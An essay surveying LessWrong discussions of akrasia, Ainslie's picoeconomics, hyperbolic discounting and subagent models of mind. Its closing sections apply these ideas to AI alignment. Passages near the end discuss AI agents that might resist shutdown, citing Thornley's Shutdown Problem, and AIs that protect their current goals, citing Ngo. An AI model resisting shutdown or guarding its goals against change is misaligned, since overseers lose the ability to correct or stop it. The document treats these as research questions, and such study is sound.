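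Refusing the first pill would be safe but would waste several million dollars. Alexander's solution is a Schelling fence, named after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a point that people settle on because it stands out. Gandhi can swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Involving the friend makes the limit a precommitment, which works if Gandhi after five pills values the possessions more than the extra money.

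The oath alone is harder to explain, because the 95% Gandhi would like to swear the same oath at 90%. He keeps the first oath because breaking it would show that he doesn't keep his oaths. If he moves the limit once, the 90% Gandhi will presumably move it again, and the 95% Gandhi does not want to end up a murderer either. So he is choosing between stopping at 95% and continuing until he becomes one.

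Alexander applies this reasoning to playing the computer game *Civilization* past his bedtime. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 they still do. If he decided early in the evening to stop at midnight, he can see the choice as between stopping now and "probably playing all night". This is a personal rule in Ainslie's sense, with midnight as its bright line. A player who first thinks about the problem at 12:01 needs another boundary that stands out, such as the end of the turn, because 12:10 is no better a stopping point than 12:20.

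### One choice or many

Zvi Mowshowitz, another LessWrong writer, described in 2011 how he had lost 100 pounds using a method he identified with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal to choose as if determining the output of every instance of the same decision procedure. Yudkowsky meant the theory for problems like Newcomb's, where a predictor has already modelled the chooser. Mowshowitz says he used the method before he learned of the theory, and he lists ciphergoth's post among alternative approaches, so the method's resemblance to Ainslie's ideas seems mostly coincidental.

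He used to stop at a pizzeria for garlic knots on his way home from class. One day he reasoned that whatever he chose now, he would choose every time he was in the same situation. He then asked himself whether he would go without the knots if he could have, that day, the full effect of never having eaten them. The answer was clearly yes, and he never stopped there for a snack again. He extended the method to the rest of his diet, cutting three meals a day to two, giving up snacks, and tightening his rules whenever his weight rose too far above a baseline.

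This resembles bundling, except that Ainslie's chooser treats today's choice as evidence about later ones. In the earlier example of four choices between 60 now and 100 five days later, waiting was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of later success by about 74 percentage points. Mowshowitz's chooser doesn't estimate that effect, because it treats all four choices as outputs of one procedure. Waiting today then means waiting every time, and lapsing once and reforming tomorrow is not an option.

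Treating the choices as one decision avoids two difficulties in Ainslie's account. A person can start without a record of past successes, and she does not have to predict her own behaviour when she ought to be deciding, which was Scott-Kakures's worry. But the later choices have to be the same decision, and in ordinary life they rarely are. One reader pointed out that people sometimes refuse junk food because they have been eating it all week, and stop procrastinating because they have procrastinated all month. Another found that the method worked "like a charm" for flossing his teeth, where he faces almost the same choice every night. When the situations are only similar, a person has to judge how closely tomorrow's decision will follow today's, which is the question Ainslie started with.

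Mowshowitz's question about the garlic knots also makes the chooser compare costs and benefits as if both arrived today. Bundling, by contrast, leaves the later rewards discounted, so waiting won by only 104 to 101 in the earlier example. If the chooser instead imagines having always waited, she compares 100 today with 60 today, and waiting wins easily. One commenter thought this comparison, rather than anything in decision theory, explained why the method worked. That seems plausible, since it would help someone who had never heard of timeless decision theory.

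Mowshowitz cautioned that diets of this kind almost never work, and that he had unusual advantages, including very strong willpower and an existing liking for rules.

A late commenter on Yudkowsky's attack on discounting objected that a person's momentary selves need not wage war. The commenter suggested that they could strike bargains, make commitments that third parties enforce, or apply timeless decision theory. The commenter thought timeless reasoning might give the 2008 self in Yudkowsky's example some bargaining power, even though the 2009 self moves last, but did not work out how much.

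### Is bargaining the problem?

Eby first judged Ainslie's theory from a summary and a couple of articles, and found it massively overcomplicated for anyone who wanted results. After reading the book, he credited it with two useful ideas: that appetites can be conditioned and that reward differs from pleasure. But he said it contained no solutions, and that people who wanted to change needed "coherent volition across time, not continuous conflict and bargaining". In a comment on ciphergoth's post, he compared such advice to steering a car from the back seat with ropes tied to the front wheels.

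Eby's alternative starts from dread. A student with an unfinished essay feels bad whenever she thinks of it, and after enough repetitions the thought of writing makes her feel bad too. She concludes that she dislikes writing, when she is actually bothered by the pressure to finish the essay. Eby's remedy is to remove that pressure. He suggests that she notice her body's reaction to the thought of the task, such as a clenched gut, and try different techniques until the reaction stops.

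This account describes something that a conflict between two attractive rewards leaves out, but it doesn't cover every case. One reader objected that she had no bad feelings about sleep, yet stayed up reading even when she was tired because she enjoyed the book more. Eby replied that this might be akrasia but was not what he meant by chronic procrastination, so the theories may explain different failures. Eby's evidence came from his own clients, and he gave no figures. His complaint about the missing cure is reasonable for a reader who wants help, but it does not show that Ainslie's explanation is wrong. Ainslie himself also warns of the harm that rules do.

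### Doubts about the discount curve

Ciphergoth had called hyperbolic discounting "an empirically very well confirmed result". A later post, *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?*, questioned this, citing a 2011 paper by economists Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström. They offered 413 Danish adults choices about money and estimated an average discount rate of only 5.6% a year. They found no sign of the extra jump in value for immediate rewards that Laibson's curve predicts. With a more flexible curve, they estimated an annual rate of 6.7% over one day and 5.1% over a year, a difference too small to distinguish the curve from exponential discounting.

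The rate is low partly because they allowed for the declining value of extra money. If a second thousand kroner is worth less to someone than the first, she may turn down a larger, later sum without being very impatient. Without this correction, they estimated a rate of 18.3%.

The post suggested that hyperbolic discounting might be a trait of the young, since nearly all the earlier evidence came from students. A commenter pointed out that the same economists had also tested students in Copenhagen and found little sign of it there either. The post also argued that a bias this large ought to make people easy to exploit, yet the diet and gambling industries are fairly small. It added that Beeminder, an online service built on Ainslie's ideas, was useful but no breakthrough. Beeminder lets users change or drop a goal at any time, but the change takes effect only a week later, when temptation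 should matter less. Readers offered credit cards and payday loans as examples of exploitation, but one noted that these show that some people are very impatient, not that their preferences reverse. Subscriptions with a cheap introductory period are a better example, because people sign up intending to cancel and then put it off.

Studies of money may be a poor test in any case. *notes on breakdown of will* (2017) remarks that exponential curves tend to appear when rewards are easy to measure and exchange, as money is. *Prepared to wait?* (2012), in The Psychologist, reported another challenge to hyperbolic discounting, by Daniel Read and colleagues, and a LessWrong reader likewise objected that money feels abstract until one spends it. The Danish results are strong evidence that adults can be consistent about money, but much weaker evidence that they can be consistent about temptations such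 as whiskey.

LessWrong readers also discussed whether a hyperbolic curve might be perfectly rational. Peter Sozou showed that it can come from uncertainty about risk. If a promised reward has a known chance of disappearing each day, a sensible person discounts it exponentially. Suppose instead that she does not know the daily risk, λ, and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging over the possible risks gives Ainslie's formula exactly:

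V = A × E[e^(−λD)] = A / (1 + kD)

Yet this person never reverses her preference. Take the earlier choice between 60 in ten days and 100 in fifteen, with k at 0.2. At the start she values the 100 at 25 and the 60 at 20, so she prefers the 100. If both rewards are still on offer ten days later, she has learned that the risk is probably low, and her k falls to about 0.067. The 100 is then worth 75 to her, so she still prefers it to the 60, which she could now have immediately.

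So the shape of the curve does not show that people are inconsistent. Ainslie's classroom exercise with cheques can't show this either, because people answer both questions at one sitting and nobody sees whether they later change their minds. His pigeons are better evidence of inconsistency, because they worked to keep the early food out of their own reach.

### From successive selves to standing parts

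Other LessWrong writers kept the idea of inner conflict but divided the mind differently. Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, built on a model by Wei Dai, another contributor, in which an unconscious master controls a conscious slave. In Alexander's version, the conscious mind works as a public relations agency. The unconscious pursues sex, status and survival, while the conscious mind believes in more admirable goals and so can profess them without lying. Akrasia occurs when the unconscious declines to act on those goals. It cannot always decline, because other people, and eventually the conscious mind, would notice the hypocrisy.

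Alexander's example is crossing the street to avoid a beggar. If he wanted to give, he would stay on the same side, and if he didn't, he could refuse. By crossing, he keeps his money and his belief that he is compassionate. This is closer to Hanson's account of hypocrisy than to Ainslie's theory, since the two parts of the mind differ in what they want rather than in how long they will wait for it. A commenter proposed testing whether people suffer less akrasia when they can impress others only by reaching a goal, as he thought they should, than when working towards it is enough. He wasn't sure his own life fit this prediction. Another reader rejected the division altogether, saying that she was sometimes conflicted but had never felt divided.

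McCluskey reintroduced discounting in a 2016 essay on willpower. He models the mind as many subagents, each about as sophisticated as a three-year-old and concerned with a narrow goal. Some goals, such as avoiding hunger, are immediate, while others bring benefits only after years, so the subagents conflict over how much to discount the future. He thinks willpower is high when a person feels safe and her short-term subagents are satisfied with their progress. He had written 90% of the essay before he remembered that Ainslie's book was relevant, and he could not say how much it had influenced him.

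Conflict between persistent parts of the mind can produce preference reversals even if every part discounts exponentially. Suppose one part does not discount at all, another halves a reward's value for each day of delay, and the mind averages the two. Offered 60 now or 100 in five days, it values the 60 at 60 and the 100 at about 52, so it takes the 60. Ten days earlier, it values them at about 30 and 50, so it prefers to wait. Each part's discount rate stays the same, but the impatient part places almost no value on either reward when both are far away.

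McCluskey's subagents can also bargain in a way that successive selves cannot, because a subagent that gives something up today will still be there tomorrow to be repaid, or to make trouble if it isn't. His hunger subagent used to complain on days when he restricted his calories, but it accepted those days with little complaint once he had reliably let it eat its fill the next day.

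## Minds as coalitions of subagents, human and artificial

McCluskey sketched his subagents in a single essay. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, built a much fuller model in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a sequence of posts he began in January 2019. He thought many of the site's founding posts wrongly assumed that a person is a single agent with one set of beliefs and goals. That assumption makes it natural to blame irrationality on cognitive biases, but in his view learning about biases does not make people much more effective.

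### Bids and protectors

Sotala starts from global workspace theory, which describes consciousness as a shared space through which separate brain systems exchange information. His subagents compete to put things into that space and react to what is already there. For example, one might respond to boredom by producing an intention to look at the phone.

Sotala uses a model of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps select actions, to explain how one intention wins. Different brain systems send bids for or against an action, and a strong bid inhibits the competing systems until one action dominates. In his example, someone is eating in a restaurant in Jurassic Park when two velociraptors charge in. Hunger had been the highest bidder, but the threat system outbids it and the diner runs.

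Some bids also carry more weight than others, especially those of protectors, which are subagents that block behaviour linked to past pain. The idea comes from Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy that Sotala had twice dismissed as nonsense, as he recounts in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*. He illustrates it with Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes Eric say yes to every request, which leaves him no time for himself as an adult. Refusing still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

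Sotala calls a mind coherent if it switches to a better strategy once it becomes aware of one. People often do this, for instance when someone points out a quicker order for their daily chores. He thinks they can change a behaviour when the mind as a whole finds it likely enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted subagent is blocking it, and they have enough slack in their lives to evaluate it. Otherwise they may carry on as before while part of them objects, which fits his description of akrasia as "subagent disagreement about what to do."

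The condition about slack has some experimental support. Sotala quotes a review by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and colleagues, who report that chronically stressed rats keep responding out of habit even when the value of the outcome has changed. The case for protectors rests more on experience in therapy. Since a protector can work without the person noticing, one can also too easily explain any failure to change by assuming a hidden protector.

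Sotala's *Sequence introduction* names neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation among his sources, but not Ainslie. His post on akrasia, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, doesn't mention Ainslie either. It quotes *The Society of Mind* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky once kept himself working on a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, and concluded that his "agency for Work" had used Anger to stop Sleep. He thought such tricks were necessary because a part that could switch off sleep directly would soon wear out the body. The post comes closest to intertemporal bargaining in Minsky's remark that people who promise themselves rewards for working don't always keep the bargain.

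Ribbonfarm's *The Government Within* (2013), by a blogger who had studied with Minsky, contrasts Minsky's cognitive approach with Ainslie's, which is rooted in drives, rewards and quantitative utility theory. Sotala's stated sources suggest that he reached a similar picture without drawing directly on Ainslie, though some indirect influence is possible because LessWrong had been discussing Ainslie for ten years when Sotala began.

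### One evening, two explanations

Suppose a woman plans to spend an evening writing a report, but watches television when the evening comes. In Ainslie's model, she sincerely meant to write when she made the plan, and her preference reversed only because the television is now near. The remedy is a personal rule, such as writing for an hour before watching any television.

In Sotala's model, she may never have changed her mind. One subagent has always expected writing to be best. Another, the protector, expects it to end badly, perhaps because a manager once humiliated her over a draft, and it becomes active when she opens the document. A rule would not change that expectation. Sotala would try to integrate the two subagents by finding out what the protector fears and whether the danger still exists. If the manager has left, the protector may relax once she takes this in. If the manager is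 still there, she could show the draft to a kinder colleague first.

This account seems to capture akrasia in the strict sense, which Ainslie's has trouble with, because part of her still judges that she ought to be writing while she watches. But Sotala also says that if a protector thinks an option is terrible, that option isn't the better one from the point of view of the whole system. On that reading, she isn't acting against her overall judgement.

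Delay matters in Sotala's model only because a distant reward is more likely never to arrive. Sozou analysed this uncertainty, and it gives the person choosing no reason to switch merely because the evening has come.

To tell the explanations apart, one could seat her in front of the television with the document open and ask for binding decisions about tonight and an evening next week, with the deadline for the later evening postponed to match. If she chooses television tonight but writing next week, nearness is the likely cause, because her surroundings and her beliefs about the report are the same for both decisions. If she refuses to write on either evening, a standing fear is more plausible. The test is imperfect, because a protector might resist writing more strongly when the threat is close.

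A more informative test would change how many later evenings she thinks will go the same way as tonight, without changing her beliefs about the report. Ainslie's theory predicts that she will write more often when she thinks more evenings depend on her choice, and Sotala's gives no particular reason to expect this. The experiments in which students were told that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones were tests of this kind. Their results favour Ainslie, though only for small sums of money and slices of pizza.

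Heavy drinking is harder for Ainslie's theory to explain. In 2021 Alexander proposed that parts of the brain submit evidence for different actions and that a person takes the action with the strongest evidence. Sotala replied that he wasn't sure this really differed from his own model. Alexander used the idea to explain why many alcoholics quit only after they "hit bottom", when the evidence against drinking has become overwhelming. On Ainslie's account, years of broken resolutions should leave a drinker with little faith in another one. Ainslie could answer that disaster raises the stakes of each later choice, but the observation fits Alexander's theory more directly.

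### Are the parts really agents?

Several readers doubted that Sotala's subagents were agents. One, drawing on Mark Lippman's work, suggested that they are only expressions of hidden beliefs and goals that a single background process acts on. Eric's first protector would then be a belief that disagreement is dangerous, together with the behaviour that follows from it. Sotala found this very plausible but did not know how to test it against his own version. His wiki entry on subagents also allows that the parts may be passive sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time.

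Eby, the self-help coach who had criticised Ainslie's theory, objected that dividing a person into many smaller people explains nothing. Sotala answered that his subagents were more like simple learning programs, each of which acts to bring about or prevent something and adjusts according to how well it succeeds. Another reader argued that people who use the word "agent" will credit parts of their minds with strategies those parts don't have, and so feel stuck more often than they need to.

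The objection does little to weaken Sotala's remedy, since a person can correct a false belief whether or not it belongs to an agent. It matters more for bargaining, because a bare belief can't accept a deal of the kind McCluskey made with his hunger subagent. It affects Ainslie's theory less, because his interests are sets of behaviours that rewards maintain. *Behavioral (pico)economics and the brain sciences* (2005), a comment on his theory, argues that the brain may well have local processes for estimating value but is less likely to have local processes for interests.

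### Aligning an AI with a divided person

One reader asked Sotala what his model implied for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. The reader thought any real solution would have to respect people's internal incoherence, but hoped that several simple subagents might be easier to model than one convoluted set of preferences. In *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, moridinamael (2021) likewise supposes that a person's apparent choice arises from a consensus among her subagents.

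Sotala replied that human values are scattered across the models held by different subagents. He thinks those values mostly concern experiences that a person has learned to classify as good or bad, rather than facts about the physical world. For example, someone may use her knowledge of social life to get into situations where she feels loved, but she values the feeling itself.

If Sotala is right, an AI that learns what someone wants by watching her choose will get different answers depending on which subagents are influential at the time. He notes that some subagents gain power when a person is afraid or sexually aroused. He thinks people need principles that all their subagents can broadly accept, partly to stop a temporarily powerful one from doing something the others will immediately reverse. Ainslie's personal rules do a similar job, although he explains changes in what a person wants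 by how close the rewards are, while Sotala explains them by shifts of power between subagents.

Sotala also doubts that it is useful to rank possible worlds from better to worse in general, and compares this to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw. He sees ethics as a continuing negotiation about particular problems. An AI that ranked outcomes once and then maximised the ranking would end this negotiation, a danger similar to Hanson's worry about fixing our ideals in a machine. But an AI that took part in the negotiation would have to decide how much weight to give Eric's protectors, especially if therapy could persuade them to relax. Sotala described his thoughts on alignment as fragmentary, and he leaves this question open.

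### Weakness of will in machines

Alexander applied the idea of inner conflict to AI in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to *Slate Star Codex*. He suggests that willpower is a struggle between a planning module, which pursues abstract long-term goals, and simpler instincts. Which one wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which has received more reinforcement.

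He then imagines an AI that learns a task by gradient descent, the usual method of repeatedly adjusting a neural network to improve its performance. The AI first acquires something like reflexes. Some of these may later develop into a planner, but training will at first favour the reflexes because the new planner will be worse at most things. Training should favour the planner more as it improves, but in some situations the finished system might still follow a reflex instead of its plan. Alexander concludes that we might get AIs with weak wills before we get the single-minded AIs of many risk stories.

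The argument does not depend on how an AI discounts future rewards, so even one that discounted them exponentially could be weak-willed in this way. A personal rule would help only if the planner could enforce it against the reflex.

The animal research that Sotala quotes describes the opposite order, in which behaviour usually begins under goal-directed control and becomes habitual after long practice. Both accounts could be true, since Alexander describes how a planner first arises, while Redgrave and colleagues describe how control of a familiar task shifts from an existing planner to habit. If so, more training would not always strengthen the planner, because it could also create new habits for the planner to overcome.

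An AI agent would give strong evidence of weakness of will if it reliably worked out the right action, was able to take it, and instead did something that earlier training had rewarded. It should do this most often in situations that resemble that training. A mistake alone is not enough evidence, because the agent may have planned badly. A stated plan is also imperfect evidence, because the process that writes the plan may not be the one that controls the action.

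### A committee with vetoes

Sotala and Alexander both treat divisions within a mind mainly as a source of failure. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a divided system can be perfectly consistent. Theorists often model a rational agent as maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. They justify this by arguing that any other agent will waste resources, for instance by paying to swap A for B, B for C, and then C for A.

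Wentworth's counterexample is a committee that chooses a pizza and changes its order only if nobody objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. If they start with plain cheese and are offered pepperoni, they accept, because one gains and the other doesn't mind. They then refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom, but accept a pizza with both. If they had been offered mushroom first, they would have refused to swap it for pepperoni. The committee never pays for a series of trades that returns it to the pizza it started with, yet it has no fixed preference between the two toppings and keeps whichever it has when offered the other.

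Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any set of preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. It can also represent choices that depend on history, such as those of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Human choices often depend on history, so he proposed that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers.

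As one reader pointed out, the result shows that a committee could make the same choices as a person, not that the person's mind contains one. It also leaves out the behaviour Ainslie set out to explain. In Yudkowsky's example, someone pays a dollar to swap B for A and later pays another dollar to swap back. A committee with fixed tastes would never make both payments, because they would leave every member who values money worse off. The committee would reverse its choice only if its members' power or tastes changed over time.

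### Why the members might merge

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded Wentworth that the committee wastes something after all. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives a version of their conversation, and Wentworth and a co-author set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). The original committee can be interpreted as a utility maximiser that rates pepperoni and mushroom equally, so they used a new example, in which John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

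| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any offer to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If the two offers are equally likely, David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, David's rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. The agreement also gives the pair a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so together they act like one utility maximiser.

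The bargain needs adjusting if David would have to give way more often than John. If the anchovy situation is three times as likely as the mushroom one, David expects 2.5 with the vetoes and only 2.25 if both men give them up, so he would refuse. Both can still gain if John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third, decided by a random draw when they sign. David then expects 2.75, and John expects 1.5 instead of 1.25.

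After the draw, though, one of them will want to back out. Two times in three, David keeps his veto and John is left with 1, less than he had before signing. A court could hold John to the contract, but a person's interests have no court to enforce their agreements. On Ainslie's account, they cooperate only because each lapse makes later cooperation less likely.

Wentworth and his co-author acknowledge other gaps in their argument. The coalition's members don't think ahead when they refuse trades, yet they sign a contract for the sake of the future. They also need to agree on how likely each offer is. Commenters added that making contracts takes resources, and that bargaining may break down over an irreversible choice, as when two people on a desert island await a boat that can save only one of them.

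The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection. An agent that looks ahead can trade mushroom for anchovy whenever it sees that it will be able to trade the anchovy for pepperoni, so it doesn't need to settle how mushroom and anchovy compare in general. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it has, so it has no reason to change its preferences. This is a good answer to the claim that incomplete preferences are unstable by themselves. It doesn't rule out a designer or training process that looks ahead on the agent's behalf and completes its preferences, and Thornley grants that training might do this.

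The result matters for his proposal in *The Shutdown Problem*, which is to train AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can turn them off. The idea is that an agent with no preference between shutting down sooner and later would not give anything up to prevent either. If such agents tended to complete their preferences, the safeguard could disappear.

### Coalitions that stay coalitions

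Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a group of agents often has good reason not to merge into one utility maximiser. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, he asked what might stop increasingly intelligent AIs from converging on a single simple goal, and suggested that they might deliberately protect the goals they already have. In his 2025 work, he asks how agents with different goals could form a larger agent. Ngo lists Ainslie's picoeconomics among the mathematical ideas he is trying to extend.

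Ngo imagines Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last. A theorem by the economist Harsanyi implies, under certain assumptions, that a utility maximiser acting for them both must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever is given more weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the maximiser is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the smallest incentive could sway it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for control, but the loser would then want to break the agreement, as John does after the draw.

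Ngo instead proposes that agents agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, neither has to trust the other. For subagents within one mind, he suggests prediction markets to combine their beliefs, auctions to decide which of them carries out a plan, and voting to settle what they value.

One commenter answered that if Alice values each cake equally, she should accept a deal that gives all the cake to whichever of the two agents is cheaper to supply. She would get nothing half the time but more than twice as much otherwise. Ngo replied that such a deal would reward deception about costs, and that whoever learned no more cake was coming would defect. Another commenter argued that two merging AIs would not settle for a deal if both could do better, and that the best deals produce a utility maximiser.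 That conclusion holds in an idealised bargain, while Ngo's case depends on agents that can't verify each other's claims or foresee every decision they will face.

A later critic suggested that a coalition might pick a leader at random and collapse into a single agent. Ngo said this would usually be a bad deal for the members. He agreed that coalitions can fail this way, just as countries can become dictatorships, but said dictatorships tend to be overtaken by countries that avoid this failure. He also acknowledged that coalitional agency needs much more mathematical structure before it can count as a theory.
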